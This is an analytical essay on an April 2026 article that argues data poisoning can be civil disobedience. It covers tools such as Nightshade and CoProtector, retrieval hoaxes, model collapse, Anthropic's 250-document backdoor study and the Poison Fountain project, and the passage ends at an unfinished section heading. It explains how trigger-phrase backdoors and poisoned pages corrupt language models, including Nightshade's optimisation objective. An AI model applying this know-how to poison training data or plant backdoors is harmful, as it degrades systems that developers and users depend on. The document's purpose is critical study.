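# Data poisoning as civil disobedience: the April 2026 argument by Tanner, Vered and Cadman

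## The article and its argument

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), an article by Claire Tanner, Mor Vered and Sam Cadman, three academics at Monash University in Melbourne, argues that poisoning may in some cases be ethical civil disobedience, i.e., principled law-breaking in protest against an injustice. Writers on the subject usually treat poisoning as an attack and the people who do it as criminals. The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, published the article on 15 April 2026, and the South African site Stuff republished it in full.

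The article has fewer than 1,000 words. Tanner is a senior lecturer in sociology and gender studies, Vered a senior lecturer in data science and AI, and Cadman a research fellow in criminology. Tanner's Monash Lens profile describes work on people's experiences of illness and the technologies they turn to for help. Monash University lists Vered's interests as the interaction between humans and intelligent agents, and AI systems that can explain their behaviour to users. None of the three holds a post in philosophy or law. The argument depends mostly on those two subjects, but the article gives each only a few short paragraphs.

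### How models learn, and how people can interfere

Chatbots and image generators get their abilities from training data, a very large body of text, images or code, rather than from instructions written by hand. Developers run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model until its outputs fit the patterns in that data. The discovery that models needed so much data was a turning point in the present boom, according to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. The internet offered this data free, and programs called crawlers collect it by visiting web pages automatically and copying what they find. Adobe and Getty train their image generators only on pictures that they own or license, as Thomson and Angus (2023) note in *Data poisoning*, whereas other developers have scraped images indiscriminately, many of them under copyright.

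Anyone who can put something on a page that a crawler visits may therefore be able to influence a model. The poisoner plants false text or alters an image, a crawler copies it, the developer's filters fail to remove it, and the model learns the error in training. Thomson and Angus imagine a user who asks for a red balloon against a blue sky and gets an egg. The damage can spread to related ideas, so that poisoned pictures of a Ferrari also spoil the results of requests for other makes of car, and it grows with the number of poisoned pictures in the training data. Editing a web page does not change a model whose training has ended. The edit can affect only a later round of training, and only if a developer collects the page and keeps it.

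Tanner, Vered and Cadman define data poisoning as inserting "misleading, biased, or nonsensical content" into the data from which models learn, to make the models' outputs worse. Because the definition requires this purpose, it excludes honest mistakes and the ordinary junk on the web. Mirjalili (2025), another academic in Australia, had introduced the practice to general readers in *What is AI poisoning* as a growing problem for systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Monash authors ask whether poisoning might also be a remedy.

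### Opinion and resistance in spring 2026

Tanner, Vered and Cadman start from the observation that people in advanced economies are "almost equally worried and optimistic" about AI. The phrase closely follows a finding in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In the advanced economies, 64% of respondents felt at least moderately worried and 61% at least moderately optimistic. They rated each emotion separately, and the totals imply that at least a quarter felt both. In emerging economies, 82% were optimistic and 56% worried. Respondents in advanced economies were also split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, with 38% saying they do and 37% saying the reverse, according to Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' (2025) summary of the study, *Key findings on public attitudes towards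 AI*.

The researchers collected these answers between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, so the figures were more than a year old when the article appeared. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who were worried rose from 49% to 62% in two years. American opinion had become more negative still by March 2026, when a Quinnipiac University poll found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared that poll with four others from the same year and found more negative than positive answers in all five. Fortune (2026) reported a Gallup poll in which excitement about AI among Generation Z had fallen from 36% to 22% in a year, while anger had risen from 22% to 31%. "Almost equally worried and optimistic" is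 a fair description of the rich countries as a group in early 2025, but probably too positive a description of the United States by April 2026. In September Gallup found that wealthy countries with many daily users of AI still tended to be more fearful about the future than other countries, as Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

Opinion about governments bears more directly on the argument, because Tanner, Vered and Cadman's complaint concerns companies that act with the state's approval. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of respondents thought that AI needed regulation, and only 43% considered their country's existing laws sufficient. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), published in the same week as the article, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country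 in the comparison and far below the average of 54%. Many people, then, share the suspicion that the state is not protecting them, though polls cannot establish whether it is correct.

The article describes resistance to AI ranging from social sanctions and boycotts to strikes, protests, public outcry and lawsuits. Tanner, Vered and Cadman attribute these acts to perceived threats to jobs, ethics, safety, democracy and sovereignty, and the environment. Can Şimşek listed the same five concerns in the same order in *AI resistance* (2025), a post for HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. Şimşek also compared AI resistance in general to civil disobedience, arguing that it expresses a principled commitment to ethical, legal or democratic norms, and compared data poisoning in particular to sabotage. The Monash article repeats both comparisons and also classes data poisoning itself as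 civil disobedience.

Data poisoning was one of many tactics used against AI. Computer Weekly's *AI enters its grassroots backlash era*, a feature from early 2026, covers it alongside fan fiction writers' campaigns against platforms that host their work without consent, and the "tarpits" that web developers use to trap crawlers in endless mazes of pages. The magazine judged their effect on AI development unclear. In January 2026 a group called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to corrupted data where crawlers would find them. Landymore reported that its members wanted to damage AI systems because they saw machine intelligence as a threat to the human species. The Monash authors instead base their argument on civil and economic rights. Local opponents of data centres had more success. According to Fortune, they blocked or delayed 20 proposed projects worth $98 billion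 between April and June 2025.

Some resistance had turned violent by the week of publication. Naughton (2026), in *Tech bros, beware*, a newspaper column of 17 April, reported that a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI head Sam Altman, and that an Indianapolis councillor woke to 13 gunshots and found a note on his doorstep that read "No data centers". The Monash article's examples of sabotage are hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls and farm workers breaking machinery, and it does not discuss violence against people.

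Tanner, Vered and Cadman write that for many white-collar workers, using AI "now seems non-optional", and that the message to them is to get on board or be left behind. Lichtenberg (2026) gave an example of that message in the business press a day later, telling readers in *Most of you are rejecting AI* that the data showed they were running out of time. This pressure matters to the argument more than Tanner, Vered and Cadman make explicit. The simplest protest against a product is to stop using it, and people who cannot do so without risking their jobs might look for less ordinary forms of protest. The pressure gives that idea only some support, since the same people can still vote, sue, strike or march, and the article lists most of these options.

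### An earlier defence of poisoning

The Conversation had already published a defence of data poisoning in December 2023, by the communication researchers Thomson and Angus. They wrote about artists whose pictures companies had taken without permission to train image generators. Other researchers had recently built Nightshade, a tool that alters an image's pixels so that people see no difference but a model learns something false. Thomson and Angus thought technology companies would probably regard this as a nuisance needing a technical fix, but they themselves preferred to see it as "an innovative solution" where companies had intruded on the moral rights of artists and users. They compared it with the jagged make-up patterns that artists had designed to defeat facial recognition, and recalled that the Australian government had found the facial recognition company Clearview AI in breach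 of Australians' privacy. They also acknowledged that people could abuse Nightshade by uploading poisoned images simply to disrupt a service.

In Thomson and Angus's main example, the poisoner is the injured party and poisons only his or her own work. The poison does nothing unless a company takes that work, and a company that checked where its data came from could avoid most of the harm. This is closer to protecting one's property, so defending it does not require the idea of civil disobedience, and Thomson and Angus do not use it.

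Tanner, Vered and Cadman keep the artist's case and add much larger ones. In these, the poisoner may have suffered no personal loss, may alter pages that belong to everyone, such as those of Wikipedia, and may act for the sake of workers, voters or children in general. The justification for responding to the theft of one's own pictures does not obviously cover these cases, so the authors use the idea of civil disobedience to try to extend it from self-defence to a public cause.

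### The argument in four premises

The authors do not number the steps of their argument or present them in logical order. The steps below are arranged so that each comes after the ones it depends on.

1. AI companies, operating with the approval of the state, damage citizens' rights.
2. Where lawful practices produce serious injustice, civil disobedience can be justifiable.
3. Poisoning training data makes AI models worse, and ordinary people can do it.
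4. When people poison data in order to protect rights, their act can count as civil disobedience of this justifiable kind.

Conclusion: data poisoning may, in some cases, be ethical civil disobedience.

Tanner, Vered and Cadman state the first premise only as a condition. The sentence begins with "if", and its verb is "impact", which is weaker than "violate". The rights they list are privacy, copyright, safe and secure work, quality education, and social and sexual safety. Elsewhere they write as though the condition holds, at least in part. For instance, they repeat the description of generative AI as "industrial scale theft" that threatens a British creative sector worth £124.6 billion and more than 2.4 million jobs, without naming the person who made the charge or examining it. They offer little to persuade a reader who doubts that AI companies do serious wrong, but their argument does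 not require them to, because it concludes only what would follow if the charge were true.

Tanner, Vered and Cadman attribute the second premise to philosophers in general and illustrate it with half a sentence from John Rawls and the case of Rosa Parks. It is the least controversial of the four premises. It is also modest, since it is only the claim that civil disobedience can be justifiable in such circumstances, not an account of when it is.

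The third premise is that poisoning works and that ordinary people can do it. To show that it works, the authors cite the finding that 250 documents could compromise models of any size. Nolan (2025) described the same study more narrowly, as showing that 250 documents can plant a hidden flaw that a particular phrase triggers. To show that ordinary people can do it, the authors name several tools and some methods that need none: setting up websites with invented information, joking on Reddit, feeding models their own outputs and editing Wikipedia. They add that these methods work only if a developer trains on what people post. People usually cannot find out whether a company will use their posts. The list also does not fully fit the authors' own definition, because a joke that nobody meant to harm a model is not deliberate poisoning.

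The authors support the fourth premise by appealing to the purpose of the poisoning. They observe that discussions of poisoning commonly feature "cyber criminals" and "malicious actors", and ask what follows if someone does the same thing to protect human rights. They answer that poisoning "could align with the principles of justice" on which democratic institutions rest if it is intended to prevent mass unemployment, preserve the integrity of elections and guard against social harms. They count suicide, child abuse, isolation, the loss of human creativity and damage to the environment among these harms.

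The conclusion is as cautious as the premises. Tanner, Vered and Cadman write that poisoning "may constitute" ethical civil disobedience, and that it is "not simply an immoral cyber crime" but can be an ethically complex strategy. They end by saying that history may prove data poisoners to be on the side of good "in some cases", and their title is a question. They think poisoning could sometimes be a justified form of protest, but they don't recommend it.

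Tanner, Vered and Cadman also raise what they call a significant problem with their own argument. They say people trust AI systems too much and will keep trusting them even when the outputs become inconsistent, misleading or nonsensical. "Data poisoning then could contribute to harms it seeks to resist", they write, because it would add to the errors of systems people increasingly depend on.

### From good intention to justified act

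Together, the first two premises establish only that some civil disobedience against AI companies could be justifiable. A sit-in at a company's offices would satisfy them. The fourth premise introduces poisoning, so the conclusion depends chiefly on it. The third matters less to the argument than the space the article gives it might suggest. A protest can be civil disobedience even if it achieves nothing, so the power of poisoning doesn't affect whether it counts as civil disobedience. It does affect whether poisoning is right, since a person who knowingly puts others at risk needs some prospect of doing good to weigh against that risk.

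The fourth premise's phrase "ethical civil disobedience" contains two claims, that poisoning is civil disobedience and that it is ethical. The authors support both by appealing to the poisoner's intentions, which are relevant but not sufficient for either claim. Someone who burned down a data centre at night might have exactly the aims the authors list, but few people would call the fire civil disobedience, or think it justified, because of those aims alone. Whether a good purpose justifies an act also depends on how the person carries it out and whom it hurts. The article moves from the poisoner's good purpose to the conclusion that poisoning is justified without saying what about the act itself justifies it.

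The argument also depends on poisoning being illegal, because the definition of civil disobedience that Tanner, Vered and Cadman quote from Rawls includes only illegal acts. They describe the legal position of individual poisoners as unclear, then assume that poisoning is unlawful and ask whether it is ethical. Where poisoning is lawful, it may be ethical, but it is not civil disobedience. This applies most clearly to the methods they present as open to everyone, such as posting a joke on Reddit, since it is hard to see what law that would break.

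The authors' examples vary greatly in how directly the act serves its aim. Silverer, a tool from Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, lets people alter their own photographs to keep them out of deepfakes. If it works, it protects the user directly and immediately. Preventing mass unemployment would take many more steps. Enough poisoned material would have to reach the training data and survive there, and the resulting model would have to be noticeably worse. Employers would then have to keep staff they would otherwise have replaced, or companies or legislators would have to change course in response to the damage. The authors do not set out this or any other chain of steps. The connection between means and end is weakest for their larger aims, which are the ones that make poisoning sound like a public cause.

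Near the end, Tanner, Vered and Cadman make a concession about users that bears on this step. If people rely on AI systems regardless of quality, a well-meaning poisoner may injure strangers who have no part in the injustice, and may worsen the social harms that were the reason for acting. They do not say how much this weakens their argument. It is compatible with their conclusion that poisoning is justified "in some cases", because one sound example is enough to show that. The artist who poisons only his or her own pictures may be that example, provided that doing so breaks a law. The concession is much more damaging to the idea that poisoning could be a general answer to unemployment or election interference, since that would require models to become worse for very large numbers of people.

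The article leaves out several things that would help a reader judge these cases. Tanner, Vered and Cadman do not define civil disobedience or give conditions for engaging in it, such as having first tried lawful means. They name tools but no person or group that has used them in protest, and they cite no instance in which poisoning led a company to change how it collects data, pays creators or releases its products.

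## Kinds of data poisoning

Tanner, Vered and Cadman give eight examples of data poisoning. Four are software tools, and four are things that anyone with an internet connection can do. They count both altering family photographs before posting them and writing a falsehood into Wikipedia as poisoning, although the change to the photographs is nearly invisible, while people will read the falsehood whether or not a model learns it.

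The examples differ partly in whose data the person alters and whether the person wants to protect that data or damage the model. These aims can be hard to tell apart, because a tool may protect pictures by threatening to damage any model that learns from them. But if a developer detects the alteration and leaves the picture out of the training data, someone who only wanted to protect the picture has succeeded, while someone who wanted to make the model worse has failed.

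Kinds of poisoning also differ in whether they take effect through training or retrieval. In training, the altered data changes the model itself. In retrieval, a finished system looks up web pages while it answers, and it may repeat a false page without having learned anything from it. A company first trains a general "base" model on a huge collection of data, and other people can then fine-tune a copy by training it a little further on a small set of examples so that it specialises. Twenty altered pictures are a negligible part of a base model's training data, but they may be the whole set that someone uses for fine-tuning.

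### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze protects an artist's style against fine-tuning. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, described how a person could imitate a living artist by fine-tuning a freely available image generator on as few as 20 of the artist's works, in less than 20 minutes on a low-end graphics card. The researchers, at the University of Chicago, built Glaze so that artists would not have to either accept this or stop showing their work online, where most of them found their customers.

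Glaze uses image cloaking, which alters an image slightly so that a model trained on it learns something wrong or useless. An image generator represents a picture by its "features", a set of numbers that summarises its content and style. Glaze searches for a very small change to the pixels that moves these features towards a different style. A charcoal portrait might look the same to a person while its features resemble those of an oil painting. A model fine-tuned on enough cloaked pictures connects the artist's name with the wrong style, and its imitations look recognisably different from the artist's work. Shan and colleagues reported success rates above 92% in normal conditions and above 85% against attempts to defeat the cloak. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of their online work, 87% of the artists surveyed still judged the protection successful. These figures apply to the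 image generators of early 2023.

Nightshade, from the same laboratory, acts on the base model and so affects everyone who uses it. Older poisoning attacks on other kinds of model typically needed poison amounting to a fifth of the training data. This seemed to rule out poisoning image generators, which learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that to change what a model draws for "dog", a poisoner has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs and closely related things. In a widely used collection of 600 million captioned pictures, they found that over 92% of the nouns in the captions each went with less than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000.

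The crude way to do this is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. In the Chicago team's tests it took 500 to 1,000 such pictures, and filters could catch most of them because the captions did not match. Nightshade instead starts from a real picture of a dog with an honest caption. If x is that picture and a is a picture of a cat, the software looks for a change to the pixels, δ, that makes

D(F(x + δ), F(a)) as small as possible while ‖δ‖ < p.

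Here F gives the features of a picture, D measures the distance between two sets of features, and p limits the change to an amount people do not notice. A person who checks the result sees a correctly captioned dog, but the model receives the features of a cat under the word "dog".

The team tested this mainly by continuing to train existing models on 100,000 new pictures. In Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest model in its series, 50 poisoned pictures were enough to spoil most of the results for one word. Damaging the model more generally took many more. When the researchers attacked 250 words with 100 pictures each, a total of 25,000 poisoned pictures beside 100,000 clean ones, the model became worse at everything, including requests unrelated to those words.

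Nightshade's makers described its purpose as protective. Their goal, quoted in Boing Boing's *Nightshade, a new tool artists can use to poison AI models* (2024), "is not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed pictures so costly that developers would consider paying for licences. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, said in the University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy* that it gave "a little bit of teeth to copyright". In The Week's *Nightshade*, its creator compares it to hot sauce in a lunch that someone keeps stealing from the office fridge. Shan and colleagues noted that developers who learned to detect the poisoned pictures would leave them out of training, which would give artists what they wanted. Nightshade therefore protects its user's pictures by threatening the whole model. The hot-sauce comparison leaves out the image generator's ordinary users, who would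 also be affected though they took nothing from anyone.

This mixture of aims makes Nightshade hard to classify. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,312 Reddit posts about actions against AI. They classed most posts about Nightshade as image cloaking because it works by altering images. They classed only 4.6% of the posts as data poisoning, and most mentions of named tools in that group were of Poison Fountain. The wider definition in the Monash article would make poisoning look considerably more common.

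Glaze and Nightshade alter images in ways meant to spoil what a model learns from them, so the tools work only if a developer trains on those images. Tanner, Vered and Cadman get this backwards when they write that the tools produce images that "can't be used as training data". Their claim is also too strong, since the tools may succeed only partly, or only until developers adapt. Glaze in particular does little to a base model. When the Nightshade team tried using Glaze's method to corrupt one, they needed about 800 pictures to corrupt a single word, roughly as many as with false captions.

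### CoProtector

*CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to computer code. Three of its five authors were at Monash University. The paper was a response to GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant trained on public code regardless of its licence. Some open-source licences allow people to reuse code only if they release the result on the same terms. Many programmers objected when a closed product was trained on code they had shared on this condition.

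CoProtector can mark code or spoil it. To mark code, it plants a backdoor, a hidden association between unusual words, so that a model trained on the code tends to produce one of them when another, the trigger word, appears in its input. A programmer who suspects a company of using the code can then query the company's model with and without the trigger word and test whether the outputs differ by more than chance would explain. When the marked examples amounted to 0.1% or 1% of the original data, 500 queries were always enough. Marking had little effect on how well the models worked. Its purpose is to collect evidence, so it hardly fits the article's definition of poisoning as an attempt to make outputs worse.

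Spoiling does fit the definition. CoProtector can scramble the names in a program, mix lines from different functions, or reverse the meaning of a programmer's comments, so that "save" becomes "delete". One code-search model's score fell by 1.1% to 7.3%, depending on the method, when the spoiled examples amounted to a tenth of the original data. The largest of the three models tested was a small version of GPT-2, an early predecessor of today's chatbots.

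CoProtector differs most from Nightshade in its openness. Nightshade's designers wanted their alterations to escape detection, while CoProtector puts a notice in every protected repository (the folder that holds a project's code) so that crawlers can skip the repository and developers who respect the notice are not harmed. Sun and colleagues wrote that without such notices, the poisoned repositories would amount to "an immoral malicious attack".

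CoProtector would also include "bluff" repositories, which carry the warning but contain no poison, and repositories filled entirely with poison, which its operators would make from freely licensed code. The operators would have no work of their own to protect in these, so the plan was not purely defensive. They would aim to keep enough poison in circulation to deter people from ignoring the notices.

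### Silverer

Silverer uses image cloaking to protect people's likenesses. Elizabeth Perry, a doctoral student, leads the project at AiLECS, a laboratory run jointly by Monash University and the Australian Federal Police (AFP). According to the AFP's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, people who make deepfakes often fine-tune a model on photographs of their victim. Silverer adds a subtle pattern to a photograph before its owner posts it. A model fine-tuned on such photographs learns to reproduce the pattern instead of the person, and its pictures come out blurred or unrecognisable. Many harmful deepfakes rely on only a handful of photographs, so one person may be able to alter most of the fine-tuning data, whereas nobody acting alone can alter most of the data used to train a base model.

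Other researchers are working on the same kind of protection. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) gives the main reason for altering photographs in advance, which is that platforms can detect and remove fakes only after they have circulated. Earlier methods calculated a new alteration for every photograph, so protecting a large album took a long time. The 2026 method trains a model once and then uses it to alter new photographs.

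The police claimed less for Silverer than the Monash article does, which presents it as a way to keep pictures out of deepfakes. Commander Rob Nelson compared the tool to "speed bumps on an illegal drag racing strip" and did not expect any single method to stop the misuse of images. He added that people tend to find ways around such methods soon after they appear. According to the announcement, the police were considering using a prototype internally, and the eventual goal was an easy-to-use version for the public.

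Nelson nevertheless urged people to consider poisoning any pictures that criminals might misuse. This is good support for Tanner, Vered and Cadman's objection to treating poisoning only as a crime, since police officers here recommend much the same technique. But it also makes Silverer a poor example of civil disobedience. Its users would be defending their own photographs against private wrongdoers, not resisting AI companies, and they would have the state's encouragement and a tool it helped to fund from confiscated assets. The example supports the view that a technique can have respectable uses, but it is little evidence of whether using it against a company's base model would be one of them.

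### False websites and the hot-dog hoax

Most acts that need no tool consist of publishing something false where an AI system may find it. A false website can reach training data. DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026), published a week before the Monash article, reported an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. The auditors found pages from Pravda, a network of sites that spreads pro-Russian propaganda, and signs that language models had learned from such material.

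A single page can also change a chatbot's answers overnight, but usually for a different reason. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Schneier (2026) introduced the story in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on a well-known security blog, by saying that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data.

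The speed makes training an unlikely explanation, because developers usually spend months collecting data, training a large model and testing it. Other details point to retrieval. When Germain wrote on his page that it was not satire, the chatbots' answers became less sceptical for a while, which suggests that the systems were reading the current version. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the presenter searched for another of Germain's inventions, a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops, and the AI Overview drew on his page as she spoke. A journalist at Business Insider tried to take the hot-dog title with a page of her own and failed. Germain thought this was probably mainly because his claim had more support in search results, including from his BBC article exposing it as false. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’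 ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* called the hoax a modern version of search engine optimisation, the practice of designing pages to rank highly in search results. It also noted that hardly anyone searches for the topic. With so few competing pages, an invented one could easily come first.

The hoax was not data poisoning by the Monash authors' definition, because it did not affect the models' training data. It misled the people who asked, without changing the models. Correcting or removing the page would probably undo most of the effect, whereas a falsehood learned in training stays in the model until the developer retrains or replaces it. The same page could also poison a model if a developer later collected it for training.

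People who manipulate retrieval often have commercial or criminal motives. Germain cited a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, relied in about 44% of cases on a company's blog post that ranked its own product first. Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported the FBI's allegation that a man in Oregon used false AI Overviews to pass as an American football player. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, described a case with no sign that anyone meant to deceive an AI system. Google's AI answers drew on a company's fictional website and nearly convinced an investigative journalist that he had missed something important. These cases show that false pages can influence what AI systems tell people, but they are weak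 evidence that a protester could make a model worse.

### Reddit jokes and Wikipedia edits

Posts on Reddit can also take either route. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members discuss data poisoning. False posts of this kind once caused the search engine DuckDuckGo to display an AI summary stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This probably also happened through retrieval, because a search summary draws on web pages at the time of the search. The posters had written their own posts, but on a forum where other people look for honest answers.

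Wikipedia edits raise the question of ownership more sharply, because the poisoner changes a text that volunteers wrote and maintain for the public. GZERO Media's *Warning* described research showing that someone could time an edit so that developers copied the page while it was wrong. The developers' copy would still contain the error even if editors soon corrected the page. The researchers thought at the time that this danger was mostly hypothetical. Until editors corrected the page, the false edit would also mislead readers, and any chatbot that looked up the page would repeat it.

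### Feeding models their own outputs

The article's last example depends on an effect called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines this as the decline in performance when developers train each generation of models on more and more material generated by earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues documented it in 2024. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare material appears less often in a model's output, so each generation learns from a narrower range of examples than the one before. Suppose a phrase occurs once in every 10,000 sentences, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none contains the phrase is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If the phrase is missing, the successor cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on the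 successor's output.

The loss is permanent only if generated text replaces the original data. In the experiments of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models did not collapse when the researchers kept the real data and added the generated data to it. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on such a mixture can still be worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a mathematical result that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further, but it also concludes that developers can avoid catastrophic outcomes by accumulating data carefully.

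Developers have much more influence over model collapse than protesters do. They already train on generated data on purpose, especially in the later stages, as *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer back into the chat affects the model only if the company later trains on that conversation. Someone who posts generated text online adds a little to the large amount that other people post with no hostile purpose. Even 0.1% of a ten-trillion-word training set would be ten billion words. Trying to cause model collapse is probably the least practical of the article's eight examples for an individual.

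The table compares the eight examples, with the usual or most likely answer where an act could fall on either side.

| Act | Whose data the person alters | Protect the data or damage the model | Training or retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | The artist's own pictures | Protect | Training, mainly fine-tuning |
| Nightshade | The artist's own pictures | Protect, by threatening damage to the model | Training of the base model |
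| CoProtector | The programmer's own code, plus repositories made only to hold poison | Protect, by marking code or threatening damage | Training |
| Silverer | The user's own photographs | Protect | Training, mainly fine-tuning |
| False websites | New pages on the poisoner's own site | Damage, if the target is a model; often the aim is profit or publicity | Either, but quick effects are usually retrieval |
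| Reddit jokes | The poster's own words on a shared forum | Often neither; damage if deliberate | Either |
| Wikipedia edits | A text that belongs to the public | Damage | Either |
| Feeding models their own outputs | Generated text, added to chats or web pages | Damage | Training, if the developer keeps the text |

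## Whether poisoning by activists works

The article's third premise is that poisoning makes models worse and that ordinary people can do it. For evidence that it works, Tanner, Vered and Cadman rely mainly on one claim, in the text that Stuff republished, that 250 poisoned documents "could compromise outputs across AI models of any size". The experiment behind that number tested something much narrower, and did not show that a few hundred web pages could make any chatbot worse. If they could, a small group of protesters could do serious damage in a few days.

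### The 250-document study

The number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that a poisoner controls some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more data, so a fixed percentage soon becomes more than anyone could plausibly plant. The study tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

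The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of clean text, to see whether more of it would dilute the poison. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

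Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of its continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. The average increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

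The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share 22 times as large, yet 250 documents were enough in both cases. Under the older assumption, 0.1% of the largest model's data would have been 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The study therefore gives good reason to think planting a backdoor is easier than researchers had believed. It may even become easier as models grow, because developers collect more pages while the poisoner needs no more documents.

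### A backdoor is not a worse model

Tanner, Vered and Cadman define poisoning as an attempt to make a model's outputs worse. Souly and colleagues designed their backdoor to leave the outputs unchanged unless someone used the trigger. In a second set of experiments, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on eight standard tests, and an ordinary user would have noticed nothing. A protester who achieved the same result would put no pressure on anyone until somebody typed the trigger, a phrase that people have no ordinary reason to use.

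In its announcement of the study, Anthropic suggested a use that might matter more. Someone could put the trigger on particular websites, so that a model that looked them up would produce gibberish. This would protect the pages somewhat as Glaze protects an artist's pictures, but the model would be as good as before at everything else.

The words "any size" also go beyond the evidence. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, whereas Qwen3-235B, a freely available model from 2025, has 235 billion. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. But Anthropic had used the phrase before the Monash authors did, in the title of the same announcement, *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the study's authors, also wrote in a summary that the backdoor worked "regardless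 of model size or training data volume". As of 4 December 2026, the introduction to Anand (2026), *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, still gave the short version of the finding, that fewer than 300 poisoned files could mislead a language model.

The models in the main experiment had also gone through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When Souly and colleagues imitated this later stage on two models with the German backdoor, the backdoor almost disappeared from one and worked less than 30% of the time in the other. This was an easy test for the defender, because the new examples directly countered the backdoor by teaching the models to answer in English. Other researchers have found backdoors that survived later training, especially in larger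 models, so the question is open. But Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from beginning to end.

The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, an advantage no protester has. Anthropic thought that getting material into the data had always been the main obstacle for attackers, more than the number of documents, because anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

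Editing Wikipedia may be one way around this obstacle. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers copy, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public training set. That is roughly 1,700 times the share of poison in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. But corrupting that much of Wikipedia at the right moments would be much harder than the article suggests when it describes poisoning as something anyone with an internet connection can do.

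### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, the best-known attempt to apply the study, appeared about three months later. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reported that the project's supporters saw the study as confirmation that AI systems are easy to subvert. Zhang and colleagues date the project's release to December 2025, but Futurism reported in January 2026 that it had launched the week before, so it probably became public around the turn of the year.

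Red Hot Cyber reported that five people were involved, some of them employees of major AI companies. The claim about employees attracted journalists, but their reports all relied on The Register, a technology news site, which had it from a source. The people behind the project may well be insiders, but there is little public evidence of this.

Poison Fountain asks website owners to direct crawlers to it and generates new corrupted text or code for each request. The text mostly resembles technical documentation. The code looks normal but often contains logic errors that are hard to spot.

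The members say they want to damage AI systems, but people who discussed the project interpreted this differently. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one person took the project for a kind of copy protection that gives real data to companies that pay and poison to companies that steal. Another replied that the project's website did not read like that at all, and seemed simply to treat AI as a threat and offer a way to push back. A third argued that making AI worse for a while would give people time to stop it by other means. This last aim is the easiest to achieve, since delaying AI takes less damage than defeating it, but there would be no delay if developers could train on older data or discard the poison.

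TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described the wider movement's hope that future models will become less reliable if they learn from enough corrupted material. Nobody has established how much would be enough. The figure of 250 concerns a different question, although it can be mistaken for an estimate of that amount.

### How many people take part

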